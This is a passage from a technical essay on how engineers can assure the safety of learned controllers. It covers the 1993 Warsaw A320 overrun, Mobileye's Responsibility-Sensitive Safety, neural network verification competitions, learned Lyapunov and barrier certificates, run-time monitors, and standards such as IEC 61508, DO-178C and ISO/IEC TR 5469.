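Harper used the Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 as an example of a correct decision that ended in an accident. He based his account partly on his memory of news reports and invited corrections. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) differs from his account in several respects.

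Harper wrote that the wheel brakes waited for the aircraft's weight to settle evenly. In fact they depended on how fast the wheels were turning. The conditions involving weight applied to two other devices:

- The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, needed either a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each main landing gear leg or both sets of main wheels turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots.
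- The thrust reversers needed both main legs compressed.

The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers and thrust reversers did not begin to work until the left landing gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

Harper named an error by air traffic control as the principal cause. The Main Commission found that the tower's wind data were out of date, but attributed the accident to the crew's decisions. The cockpit instruments showed a tailwind well above the ten-knot limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The Commission added that design features of the aircraft had limited the use of its braking systems. It recommended that Airbus consider letting pilots deploy the spoilers and reversers in an emergency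 even when the conditions aren't met.

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996), Clive Leyman, an aeronautical engineer with earlier connections to Airbus, estimated how much each factor contributed, though he had to guess some of the aerodynamic values. By his estimate, when the nose wheel touched down at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes and the wheels only 9.3. The spoilers needed 6.3 tonnes on each of two legs, or 12.6 in total, so they could not have deployed at that speed even if the aircraft had been perfectly level. The other condition, that the wheels spin up, failed because the tyres were sliding on a film of water.

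Leyman calculated that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop. If the spoilers and reversers had required only one main leg and the nose wheel to be on the ground, as on the later A330 and A340, it would have needed 2,745 metres and just stayed on the runway. His text gives 2,510 metres, but in his table that figure also assumes the aircraft didn't slide. He also calculated that the existing logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots in shifting winds, which left a margin of three knots. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway about 29 knots too fast.

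Harper's verdict that the design had no flaw is hard to reconcile with that margin. The logic was meant to keep spoilers and reverse thrust from deploying in the air, where they can bring an aircraft down. But it detected the ground through leg loads and wheel speeds, and this aircraft was on the runway without satisfying either test. A proof that the aircraft could always brake after touchdown would have had to assume that touchdown loads the legs or spins the wheels, which was false that afternoon.

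The case also supports Harper in one respect. Within six months, investigators could state exactly which conditions had blocked the spoilers, and Leyman could calculate the effect of changing them, neither of which is possible with an unexplained network.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A more recent deductive design comes from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* in 2017. They began with a version of the testing objection, estimating that demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that every change to the software would mean starting again. They proposed instead to write down rules for careful driving and prove that a car that follows them never causes a crash.

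The best-known rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets the distance to the car in front. Let v be the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at up to g during a response time ρ, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than B. The safe distance is

vρ + ½gρ² + (v + gρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance that the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance that the car in front covers while stopping. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, g is 2, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared. The distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is close to the two-second gap that driving instructors recommend.

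The guarantee depends on these numbers. If a wet road reduces the braking of the car behind from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, that car needs a gap of almost 59 metres. If it keeps only the original 40, it can hit the stationary car in front at 10.5 metres per second, or 38 kilometres per hour. In their 2019 paper *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast pointed out that friction, slopes and curves all change the distance required, and that conditions can change during braking, for instance when the car behind reaches a patch of ice. If a company allows for the worst case everywhere, its car will keep very long gaps, and other drivers will keep moving into them.

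They also extended the formula, because it compares only the places where the two vehicles stop. That is enough if the vehicle in front brakes harder than the one behind. Suppose instead that a car travelling at 20 metres per second follows a lorry travelling at 10, and the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the lorry at 3. With a half-second response and no acceleration, the formula gives a following distance of 18.3 metres. The car's stopping point is just behind the lorry's, but the car hits the lorry about two and a half seconds after the lorry starts braking, while both are still moving. The impact would be gentle, at about 1.6 metres per second, but an assessor would still want to know that the rule has this exception.

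RSS also defines safety in terms of blame. If all road users follow its rules, nobody crashes, but a car that follows them can still be in a crash that somebody else causes. The rules require the car to avoid such a crash if it can do so without causing another. This may be a reasonable standard for traffic, where no car can avoid every reckless driver, but it would not support the top claim that the hospital robot injures nobody. For example, the proof would not cover an injury to a patient who steps out of a doorway without looking.

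Harper and Winfield's procedure addressed liveness but not safety, whereas the original RSS rules prevent collisions but don't ensure that the car makes progress. Ichiro Hasuo and colleagues extended RSS in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022) to derive rules that also guarantee a goal, such as pulling over and stopping on the hard shoulder. They had to divide each manoeuvre into smaller scenarios and prove the rules for each, so even a single manoeuvre can take a lot of work to prove.

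The approach is nevertheless used outside research. Mobileye builds RSS into its driving systems, and Intel, which bought the company in 2017, released a free software library that implements the rules. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, on the assumptions about other road users that such models should include. It lists the kinds of assumption to consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but does not set their values.

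RSS takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. Mobileye's cars get them from cameras and other sensors, using trained neural networks, because nobody has equations for what a cyclist looks like in the rain. If the networks miss the car in front, the formula cannot be applied to it. Mobileye uses two separate systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, expecting that both will rarely miss the same thing. Engineers would have to demonstrate that independence, and Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program is a reason not to assume it. Engineers can therefore design the braking rule deductively, but not the perception system that it relies on.

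## Learning a controller first and proving its properties afterwards

Engineers can prove properties of a controller they did not derive. The evolved docking table is a small example, since an analyst can check its entries one by one. Proof after the fact is the strongest reply to Harper. In Popper's terms, deduction can justify a controller that search discovered. How well the reply works depends on what engineers can prove about controllers too large to check this way. They can verify the trained network directly, train a proof along with the controller, or leave the controller unproven and enclose it in something whose properties they can prove.

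### Checking a whole region of inputs

A network verifier is a program that takes a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and checks whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. It either proves that none does, returns one that does (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

Suppose that a very small network sets the hospital robot's speed s from the distance d to the nearest person. It has two intermediate units of a common kind, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero:

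h₁ = max(0, d − 1.5), h₂ = max(0, d − 2.5), s = h₁ − h₂.

One rule is that the robot must not move while somebody is within 1.5 metres. If d, the person's distance in metres, lies between 0 and 1.5, then d − 1.5 lies between −1.5 and 0, and d − 2.5 lies between −2.5 and −1. Both units therefore output zero, and so does the network. This holds for every distance in the range, including untested ones.

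Another rule is that the speed never exceeds one metre per second. If the sensor reads up to four metres, h₁ lies between 0 and 2.5 and h₂ between 0 and 1.5, so interval bounds show only that s can't exceed 2.5 − 0 = 2.5. This is too loose to prove the rule. Interval bounds treat the two units as independent, but both depend on the same distance, and h₁ reaches 2.5 only at four metres, where h₂ is 1.5.

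The verifier can fix this by splitting the region at 2.5 metres. Below that distance, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 1, so the rule holds. Above it, both units are active, and the verifier can subtract their formulas instead of their ranges. Since (d − 1.5) − (d − 2.5) = 1, the speed there is exactly one metre per second, and the rule holds everywhere. If training had left the second threshold at 2.6, the same subtraction would give 1.1, and the verifier would return a counterexample such as d = 3.

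Larger networks need many more splits. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every network. In practice, most cases can't occur within a given region, and a verifier can rule out large numbers of them at once.

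### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had used a probabilistic model to calculate the best advice for each situation and stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes. Because certified avionics might not have enough memory for the table, they trained 45 networks to approximate it in less than three megabytes. These networks learned from the table rather than through evolution or reinforcement learning, but a verifier works the same way on both kinds.

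Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Testers had run an earlier version through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues pointed out that these tests could not rule out faults in the untested cases between them.

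They wrote ten properties that the networks should have. Two of them require that a network never advise carrying on when the other aircraft is directly ahead, each for a different kind of encounter. Reluplex proved each of these for 42 networks. It proved another property, about a distant and much slower aircraft, for 41 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours for each, and ran out of time on the other four. One proof about a single network took 50 hours.

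The networks are now a standard test in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. These combinations include the one property that Reluplex had failed to settle on any network.

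That speed matters for the testing objection because retraining a network can invalidate months of failure-free test hours, but developers could repeat all 186 checks in under six hours.

One of the ten properties turned out to be a poor requirement. It requires that carrying on never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which may have been to turn. A verifier can't determine whether the rule it checks describes safe flying, and none of the ten properties requires that two aircraft never collide.

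### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The competition includes much larger networks. The table gives the best result by a single tool on some of its benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Violated | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable advice throughout a region | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Camera-based aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | Output stays close to a simpler model | 59 | 1 | 60 |
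| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Same sign after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Photograph recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The ACAS Xu properties cover large parts of the input space, whereas those of the photograph network cover only slight alterations of particular photographs. For indoor recognition, the proofs cover camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot's camera moves further than that when it rolls over a door sill, so these proofs are of little use in a corridor.

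The delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues trained had 48 range readings. A useful rule to verify might be that the vehicle brakes whenever any reading falls below half a metre. The network would be small by the competition's standards, but the verifier would have to cover nearly every combination of the other 47 readings. Developers would have to try it to find out whether a verifier could prove or disprove the rule.

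Training the network so that its bounds stay tight makes verification easier but lowers its performance. One of the competition's benchmarks uses networks trained in this way to sort small photographs into ten categories. Two of them were built to withstand the larger pixel changes. The more accurate one labels only 57.7% of the photographs correctly, whereas ordinary networks exceed 90%. The other has the higher share of labels that provably survive the changes, at 35.5%.

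To include a camera in the proof, the aircraft taxiing benchmark replaces it with a second network that generates runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then treat the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it might not cover a wet taxiway at dusk, for example.

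### Whether to trust the verifier

An assessor also has to trust the verifier, but eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or unsupported by a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition and gave one such answer.

Some errors come from rounding. Katz and colleagues had already warned that Reluplex could not guarantee its results, because it used ordinary computer arithmetic for speed. In 2026 the competition included 50 problems about adaptive cruise control. The winner proved 34 properties, and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property had both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised nobody. Their rules accept a counterexample whose output misses the forbidden set by up to 0.0001, because programs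 can round the same calculation differently. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter rule, for instance that the robot stays below 0.99 metres per second when the limit is 1.

Vibecheck, the tool in second place, raises Harper's question again. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It gave no answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, which is a good test record, but an assessor might reasonably want more. She can check any counterexample by running the network on it. To check a claim that no counterexample exists, she needs the verifier to write out a proof that a much simpler program can check. It would then no longer matter who or what wrote the verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

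### What a verified network still leaves open

Most of these proofs concern one pass through a network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, distinguish this open-loop verification from closed-loop verification, which covers a machine under the network's control over time, such as a car keeping a safe distance. Larsen, Ali and colleagues, in *Robotic Safe Adaptation In Unprecedented Situations*, also note that network verifiers establish properties of inputs and outputs, not of the whole system.

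An open-loop proof would be enough to establish claim 6 in the hospital robot's safety case, that the controller commands full braking before a reported person is within 1.5 metres. If a verifier proved that claim, premise 3 would be false, because the developers would have a means of assurance other than statistical testing. They would also have a conclusive reason for a general statement about the controller, which premise 4 rules out. Premise 2 could remain true, because the controller would still be a product of induction, but the argument's conclusion would no longer follow from it. The claims about the sensors, the brakes and the patients would need the same evidence as before.

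### Learning a proof along with the controller

Closed-loop proofs need a model of how the machine responds. As in deductive design, the engineer looks for a Lyapunov function V, but a learning program proposes both the controller and V. A verifier then searches for a state in which V doesn't fall. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training examples and proposes a new controller and V. The process ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists.

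A simple case can be worked by hand. Let x be the robot's distance from the charger and v the rate at which x changes, so that v is negative while the robot approaches. Suppose training has produced a controller that sets the acceleration to −x − v. To keep the algebra short, the controller stays fixed and the learner adjusts one number, c, in

V = x² + cxv + v².

For this controller, the rate of change of V is

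−cx² − cxv − (2 − c)v².

The learner starts with c = 0, which makes the rate −2v². The verifier returns the state x = 1, v = 0, in which the robot is at rest one metre from the charger and V isn't falling. The controller correctly accelerates the robot towards the charger from there, but this V can't be used in the proof.

To make V fall in that state, c must be positive, so the learner tries 1.8. The verifier now returns the state x = 0.5, v = −1, where the robot is half a metre away and approaching at one metre per second. V rises there at a rate of −0.45 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.25.

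The second counterexample requires c to be below 1.6. The learner tries c = 1, and the rate becomes

−x² − xv − v² = −(x + v/2)² − ¾v².

Neither square can be negative, and both are zero only at the charger, so V falls everywhere else. V is also positive everywhere except at the charger, which completes the proof. The learner's two wrong guesses don't weaken it.

In real applications, V is often a neural network too. Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao introduced such a loop in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), using an automated solver to search for the counterexamples. The solver skips a small region around the goal, where V hardly changes, much as the grid check in Harper and Winfield's method fails close to the charger.

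A barrier function does the same job for safety. It is positive in states the engineer accepts and negative in hazardous ones, and the proof must show that the system can't cross from one to the other. For the hospital robot and a person standing still, d − v²/2a would work, since it is positive while the robot has room to stop. In their formal definition of a safety guarantee, Gleirscher and colleagues set out three requirements for this kind of proof, none of which depend on where the controller came from. The condition must hold at the start, every step must preserve it, and it must imply the safety claim.

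### Certificates for robots

The 2026 competition tested both kinds of function, which engineers call certificates. One set of problems involved a drone that moves in a vertical plane and whose state is described by six numbers. The α,β-CROWN team had trained a controller and a Lyapunov function, V, together. In each of the 80 problems, tools had to determine whether V satisfies the stability conditions at every state where its value lies within a given range, with an average time limit of less than half a minute. Two tools settled all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. The tool in third place overall proved none. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team had reported a year earlier that a new technique cut the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

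The safety problems used 12 networks for control tasks with two to six state variables. In each, the verifier had to show, across the task's whole bounded state space, that the certificate excludes every state that breaks the safety constraint and that the system never leaves the certified set. Three tools settled all 12 within time limits that averaged about a minute and a half, proving six and refuting six. The benchmark includes an initial and a refined certificate for each task, so an even split would be expected if refinement repaired every certificate, though the totals alone don't confirm that it did.

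Six variables are few for a robot. Harper and Winfield's simulated aircraft had twelve, so they gave each module only a few. Learned certificates could be divided the same way, but someone would then have to prove that the modules don't disturb each other.

The drone proofs also depend on an unusual model, a small network trained to approximate the drone's equations of motion. The designers used it in place of the equations because some verifiers can't handle sines and cosines. A defender of Harper could fairly object that the proofs still rely on induction, because the model itself was learned. An engineer could answer part of this by proving a limit on the difference between the network and the equations. She would still need flight tests to compare the equations with the drone, as she would for a controller derived by hand. If the drone flies outdoors, she would also need to include gusts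 of wind in the model.

Perception is a greater obstacle. The docking proof assumes that the controller knows x and v exactly. A proof for a controller that takes 48 range readings would need a model that predicts all 48 from the positions of the robot and everyone nearby, including people the sensors can't see yet. Nobody has a reliable model of this kind for a busy ward. The method also sacrifices some performance, because the learner has to reject a controller that works well if it can't find a certificate for it. The guarantee holds only within the certified region.

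For systems with a few well-understood variables, a learned certificate answers both of Harper's objections. The developers can provide a model, a goal and a proof, which is what he wanted from deductive design. In these cases deduction is available and useful, as premise 5 claims, but that is no reason to prefer controllers that an engineer derived over learned ones.

### Enclosing a controller that nobody has verified

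The third method uses a run-time monitor, a simpler, separately assured component that overrides the learned controller when it is about to leave a permitted region. This method doesn't require any proof about the controller itself. Harper's advice in 2000 to interlock an AI component with conventional ones was an early version of this idea, and his protection modules of 2006 were similar.

Suppose the hospital robot's network proposes a command every 0.05 seconds. Before passing each command on, the monitor calculates whether the robot could still stop in time after obeying it. With the brakes described in its safety case, a robot moving at one metre per second travels 0.25 metres during that step and the 0.2-second braking delay, then another metre while slowing down. If somebody is standing less than 1.25 metres away, the monitor rejects the command and brakes.

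The monitor accepts only commands that leave the robot room to stop, so mathematical induction proves that the robot always has room to stop. The proof doesn't depend on the network and would hold even if a random number generator chose the commands. The monitor can be a few lines of code that an engineer derives, tests and verifies by conventional methods.

Lui Sha described a general form of this arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His Simplex architecture pairs a complicated controller with a simple, trusted backup that takes over when the system nears the edge of the region where the backup is known to work. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied a similar idea to policies. Their shield is a program built automatically from a safety rule written in temporal logic and a simplified model of the surroundings.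 It either gives the policy a list of safe actions or corrects an unsafe choice, both during training and in service.

A shield must always have a safe action left to choose. Gleirscher and colleagues' definition of a valid machine includes the corresponding condition that it can take some next step in every permitted state. For a wheeled robot, the safe action is usually to brake. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup controller must be able to fly it, which requires a much harder proof.

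### The price of containment

The monitor's calculation assumed that the person stands still. If a person instead walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, they cover almost 3.4 metres in the 2.25 seconds the robot needs to stop from its top speed. The monitor would then have to brake for anyone within 4.6 metres, and in a busy corridor the robot might never reach its charger. If the hospital limited the robot to 0.3 metres per second, the monitor would have to brake only for people within 1.4 metres, so the robot could reach its charger, but slowly.

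A monitor guarantees safety but not liveness, so the developers still need to show that the learned controller does its job. Statistical testing is often practical for this. To claim that fewer than one docking in 100 fails, they need about 300 successful trials, which ten robots could complete in a few days. A failed docking leaves the hospital with a flat battery, not an injury. The objection to testing is strongest for rare disasters, which the monitor handles.

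The controller and the monitor can also affect each other. A policy trained without the monitor may behave badly in the unfamiliar states that follow an override, for example by repeatedly driving forward and being stopped. Training it with the monitor avoids that problem, but if the monitor prevents every collision, training never penalizes the policy for getting too close, and it may rely on the monitor to brake every time. Developers can discourage this by subtracting from the policy's reward for each override. The injury claim doesn't depend directly on how often the monitor steps in, but frequent overrides wear the brakes that the claim relies on.

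A trial can use human pilots as the backup. In April 2024 the American defence research agency DARPA announced that machine-learned controllers had flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could disable the controller, and DARPA said they had not needed to do so during the dogfights. The flights are good evidence that a learned controller can handle a fast aircraft in demanding conditions, but weaker evidence for containment, because a pilot's readiness to take over doesn't provably limit what the controller can do, and a hospital can't put a safety driver on every robot.

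### Keeping an adaptive engine controller within limits

Engineers at York had applied containment to controllers that keep learning in service, the case Harper's contemporaries thought least hopeful. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues describe SCANN (Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network), a neural controller for a jet engine. Its main hazard is surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can destroy the engine. Before deployment, safety engineers analysed how each controller output could contribute to a hazard and derived limits from that analysis. The controller could then adapt its behaviour in flight, but only within those limits, which were the subject of the safety argument.

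They agreed with Harper that a record of good performance is not enough on its own for certification, but they thought learning could still be used because the analysis of the limits supplies the evidence that the record lacks.

They also reported that deriving limits by hand was impractical for controllers with several inputs, and that engineers can't treat an engine's controllers separately because each affects the others. Fixed limits can also become wrong when conditions change, and a monitor that enforced them in an emergency could cause a crash. In normal flight, the engine should keep a surge margin of 6.6% and a turbine blade temperature of 813°C. But a pilot trying to avoid an imminent collision needs maximum thrust, and it may be safer to accept a margin of 1% and a temperature of 1,730°C.

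Kurd and colleagues therefore proposed a system that would reassess the risks in flight and set new limits itself. Letting the limits change would make the enclosure almost as hard to assure as the controller inside it. They acknowledged that the system would need trustworthy sensors and a model accurate enough to predict how risks will develop before its plans go out of date. Changing the limits could also cause a sudden jump in the controller's output. They offered only an outline of a safety argument.

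Larsen and colleagues face the same difficulty in RoboSAPIENS, a European project that began in January 2024 and aims to let robots adapt to situations their designers did not foresee. When a robot detects a change, one program plans an adaptation and another verifies it, partly by simulation. A separate checker sits between these programs and the robot's ordinary control software. Larsen and colleagues keep the checker even for plans that have passed verification, because the assumptions behind the verification may be false. For example, a ship may have to steer a zigzag course to collect new data about its handling, and the checker should allow this only when the ship has enough clear water around it. Their paper describes planned work, so it doesn't yet show how well the checker works.

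They put "guarantee" in quotation marks because wrong sensor data would mislead the whole system. The hospital robot's monitor has the same weakness. It can't brake for a patient whom the sensors miss, and if it relies on the same trained network as the controller to detect people, both will miss the same patient. In a corridor, a laser scanner that stops the robot for any object, person or not, avoids this shared failure. It wouldn't work for a car at speed, which can't brake for every plastic bag, so the car's monitor also has to depend on learned perception.

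If engineers can define a safe region, reliably sense its edge and always return the robot to it, containment keeps premises 2 and 4 from undermining the safety claim. The learned controller may still be a product of induction, and nobody may be able to prove anything about it, but the safety claim no longer depends on it. Premise 3 then applies only to how well the robot does its job. A robot that helps patients out of bed would be a much harder case, because it has to touch and lift people, and letting go of someone halfway up may be more dangerous than carrying on.

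## What standards and regulators ask of learned controllers

A proof or a monitor helps the hospital only if the assessor can accept it under the rules she must follow. Many of those rules are standards, which bind developers only where a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. The older standards were written for programs whose requirements engineers set down before writing the code. Newer guidance covers programs that learn, but it is mostly meant for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. Evolution and reinforcement learning use scores instead of labels, so the guidance often fits them badly.

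### The artificial intelligence row in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software, and committees have adapted it for machinery, railways and other industries. A safety function puts or keeps equipment in a safe state when a particular hazard arises, as when the hospital robot stops for a person. Developers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level allows a tenth as many.

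The 2010 edition of Part 3, which covers software, has a table that rates techniques at each level. Engineers often read one of its rows as a verdict on AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, summarises the row as saying that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1.

The row's full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Part 7 of the standard describes the technique as using AI to forecast and correct faults while equipment is running, with rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification. Steering a robot with a learned network is a very different use of AI, so the row does not rate learned controllers. Where the row does apply, developers may still use a "not recommended" technique if they explain their reasons and the assessor agrees.

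The next row, "dynamic reconfiguration", has the same ratings and matters more for controllers that learn in service. The term originally meant moving software onto whatever hardware still works after a fault. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the identical Indian edition of the international technical report TR 5469, extends the term to a robot that changes its own connection strengths as it learns. On that reading, IEC 61508 discourages learning in service at SIL 2 and above. Both rows are under review for future editions.

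Under the zero-failure rule, ten hospital robots running day and night would need about three and a half years to demonstrate SIL 1 by testing, and 34 years to demonstrate SIL 2. A small fleet therefore needs other evidence for SIL 2 and above, and IEC 61508 lists techniques that are meant to provide it. An annex to TR 5469 notes how well each of those techniques suits AI.

| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | Interpretation for AI in TR 5469 |
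|---|---|
| Coding standards | Suitable for the general code that runs a network, very difficult for the trained model |
| Tracing system safety requirements to software requirements | Sometimes difficult for the trained model |
| Software without memory | Not appropriate |
| Formal verification | Possible in part, but hardly for the whole system |
| Probabilistic testing | Applicable, with a target probability and a systematic set of tests |
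| Analysing the effects of a change | Applicable, and developers should plan for changes in advance |

The entry on memory seems too sweeping, because many networks keep no memory between commands. The entry on tracing is better founded. The annex gives the example of a system that has to detect every pedestrian, which would require somebody to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. But it also describes a way around this problem. Existing standards for sensors that detect people define detection by measurements, such as a certain number of samples returning a value within a stated tolerance. Developers can trace a requirement like that whatever technology they use. They could require the hospital robot to brake for any object that returns enough laser samples, without defining what a patient is.

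### From requirement to code in DO-178C

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, dates from 2011. It requires developers to trace each requirement down to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. For the most critical software they must also show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. Suppose an assessor applied these objectives to a network that decides when the hospital robot brakes:

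1. The developers write a high-level requirement that the robot commands full braking before a reported person is within 1.5 metres. Learning does not get in the way of this step.
2. They write low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. For a network, only the full list of connection strengths is that detailed.
3. They trace each low-level requirement to a high-level one. Here the network fails to fit, because no single connection strength serves the braking requirement or any other. Each one contributes to many commands.
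4. They write code from the low-level requirements. This is easy, since the code only multiplies, adds and compares numbers, and a reviewer can check that it does so correctly.
5. They test the program against its requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. In a hand-written program, a branch that no test reached may reveal a missing test or a function that nobody asked for. A network runs nearly all its code on every input, so a few tests exercise everything and reveal very little.

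Steps 3 and 5 are meant to find behaviour that nobody specified. If a network brakes for everyone except people pushing drip stands, that exception is encoded somewhere in its connection strengths, and a team could complete the paperwork without noticing it.

DO-333, a supplement to the standard, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs. If a network verifier proved the braking requirement for every possible input, the proof would be better evidence than the tests in step 5. The trace in step 3 would still be missing, although an assessor might reasonably ask what it would add to the proof.

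American and European authorities treat DO-178C as one acceptable way to show that software complies with their rules, so an applicant may propose another. But the applicant then has to persuade the authority that the alternative is as good, without the precedents available to developers who follow DO-178C.

### Sorting AI by what it does

TR 5469 was an attempt to help engineers who have to make such proposals. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published it on 8 January 2024, and a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists it as current. It begins by observing that established functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It then sorts AI by how much a safety function depends on it. Its usage levels would apply to the hospital robot roughly as follows:

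| Use of AI | Usage level | May it learn in service? |
|---|---|---|
| The learned policy itself decides when to brake for people | A1 | No |
| A network inside the braking system checks for faults but takes no decisions | A2 | No |
| An evolutionary program fills in the braking table before delivery | B1 | No |
| The policy steers, and its driving affects how often a separate monitor has to brake | C | No |
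| The policy steers, and cannot affect the monitor's safety function at all | D | Yes |

The difference between levels C and D is easy to miss. Suppose the monitor fails once in every 10,000 times it has to brake. If the policy drives cautiously and the monitor has to brake ten times a day, the monitor fails about once in 1,000 days. If the policy keeps learning and drives less cautiously, so that the monitor has to brake a hundred times a day, the monitor fails about once in 100 days. The robot is then ten times as dangerous, even though the monitor hasn't changed. To claim level D, the developers would have to rule this out, for example by limiting how often the policy can approach people at speed.

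TR 5469 also has three technology classes. Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify further methods that meet the remaining safety needs. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report appeared, so the report offers no way to use such AI at levels A to C.

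These classes depend on what developers can show about a controller and hardly at all on how they found it. An analyst can check an evolved table of 256 entries like any other table, so it could plausibly be in Class I. Deep networks are more likely to be in Class II or III. Premise 2 of Harper's argument, that learned controllers are products of induction, would therefore not determine a controller's class.

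The introduction to TR 5469 nevertheless comes close to Harper's preference for models. It explains that developers can show their model meets the safety requirements when they know the scientific relationship behind a function. People often turn to AI where no scientific model exists, which makes this hard to show. In such cases, Harper advised leaving the component out or walking away. TR 5469 instead offers partial remedies, including monitors, several different networks that check one another, and statistical evaluation.

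The existing technical report on functional safety and AI gives information and good practice but, as the certification company Nemko explains of such reports, sets no mandatory requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to supply them. According to the German standards body DIN, the first part sets requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI, and for AI that helps to develop either. BSI describes the series as applicable to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning, so in principle it would cover evolution and reinforcement learning. Progress has been slow. Voting on a committee draft of the third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which gives worked examples, closed only on 11 April 2026.

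### Aircraft and cars

Aviation authorities have written more specific guidance, but they began with the easier kinds of learning. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data) and leaves reinforcement learning for a later issue. The guidance applies to systems that assist people or work alongside them, and only if the developers freeze the model before approval. In November 2025, EASA opened formal rule-making with a proposal that built on this guidance.

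EASA expects applicants to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and give quantified generalisation bounds. These bounds can be uninformative for a large network, so an applicant may depend heavily on fresh test data. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions determine which situations it encounters in training, so developers can't collect a representative set of examples first and train the policy afterwards.

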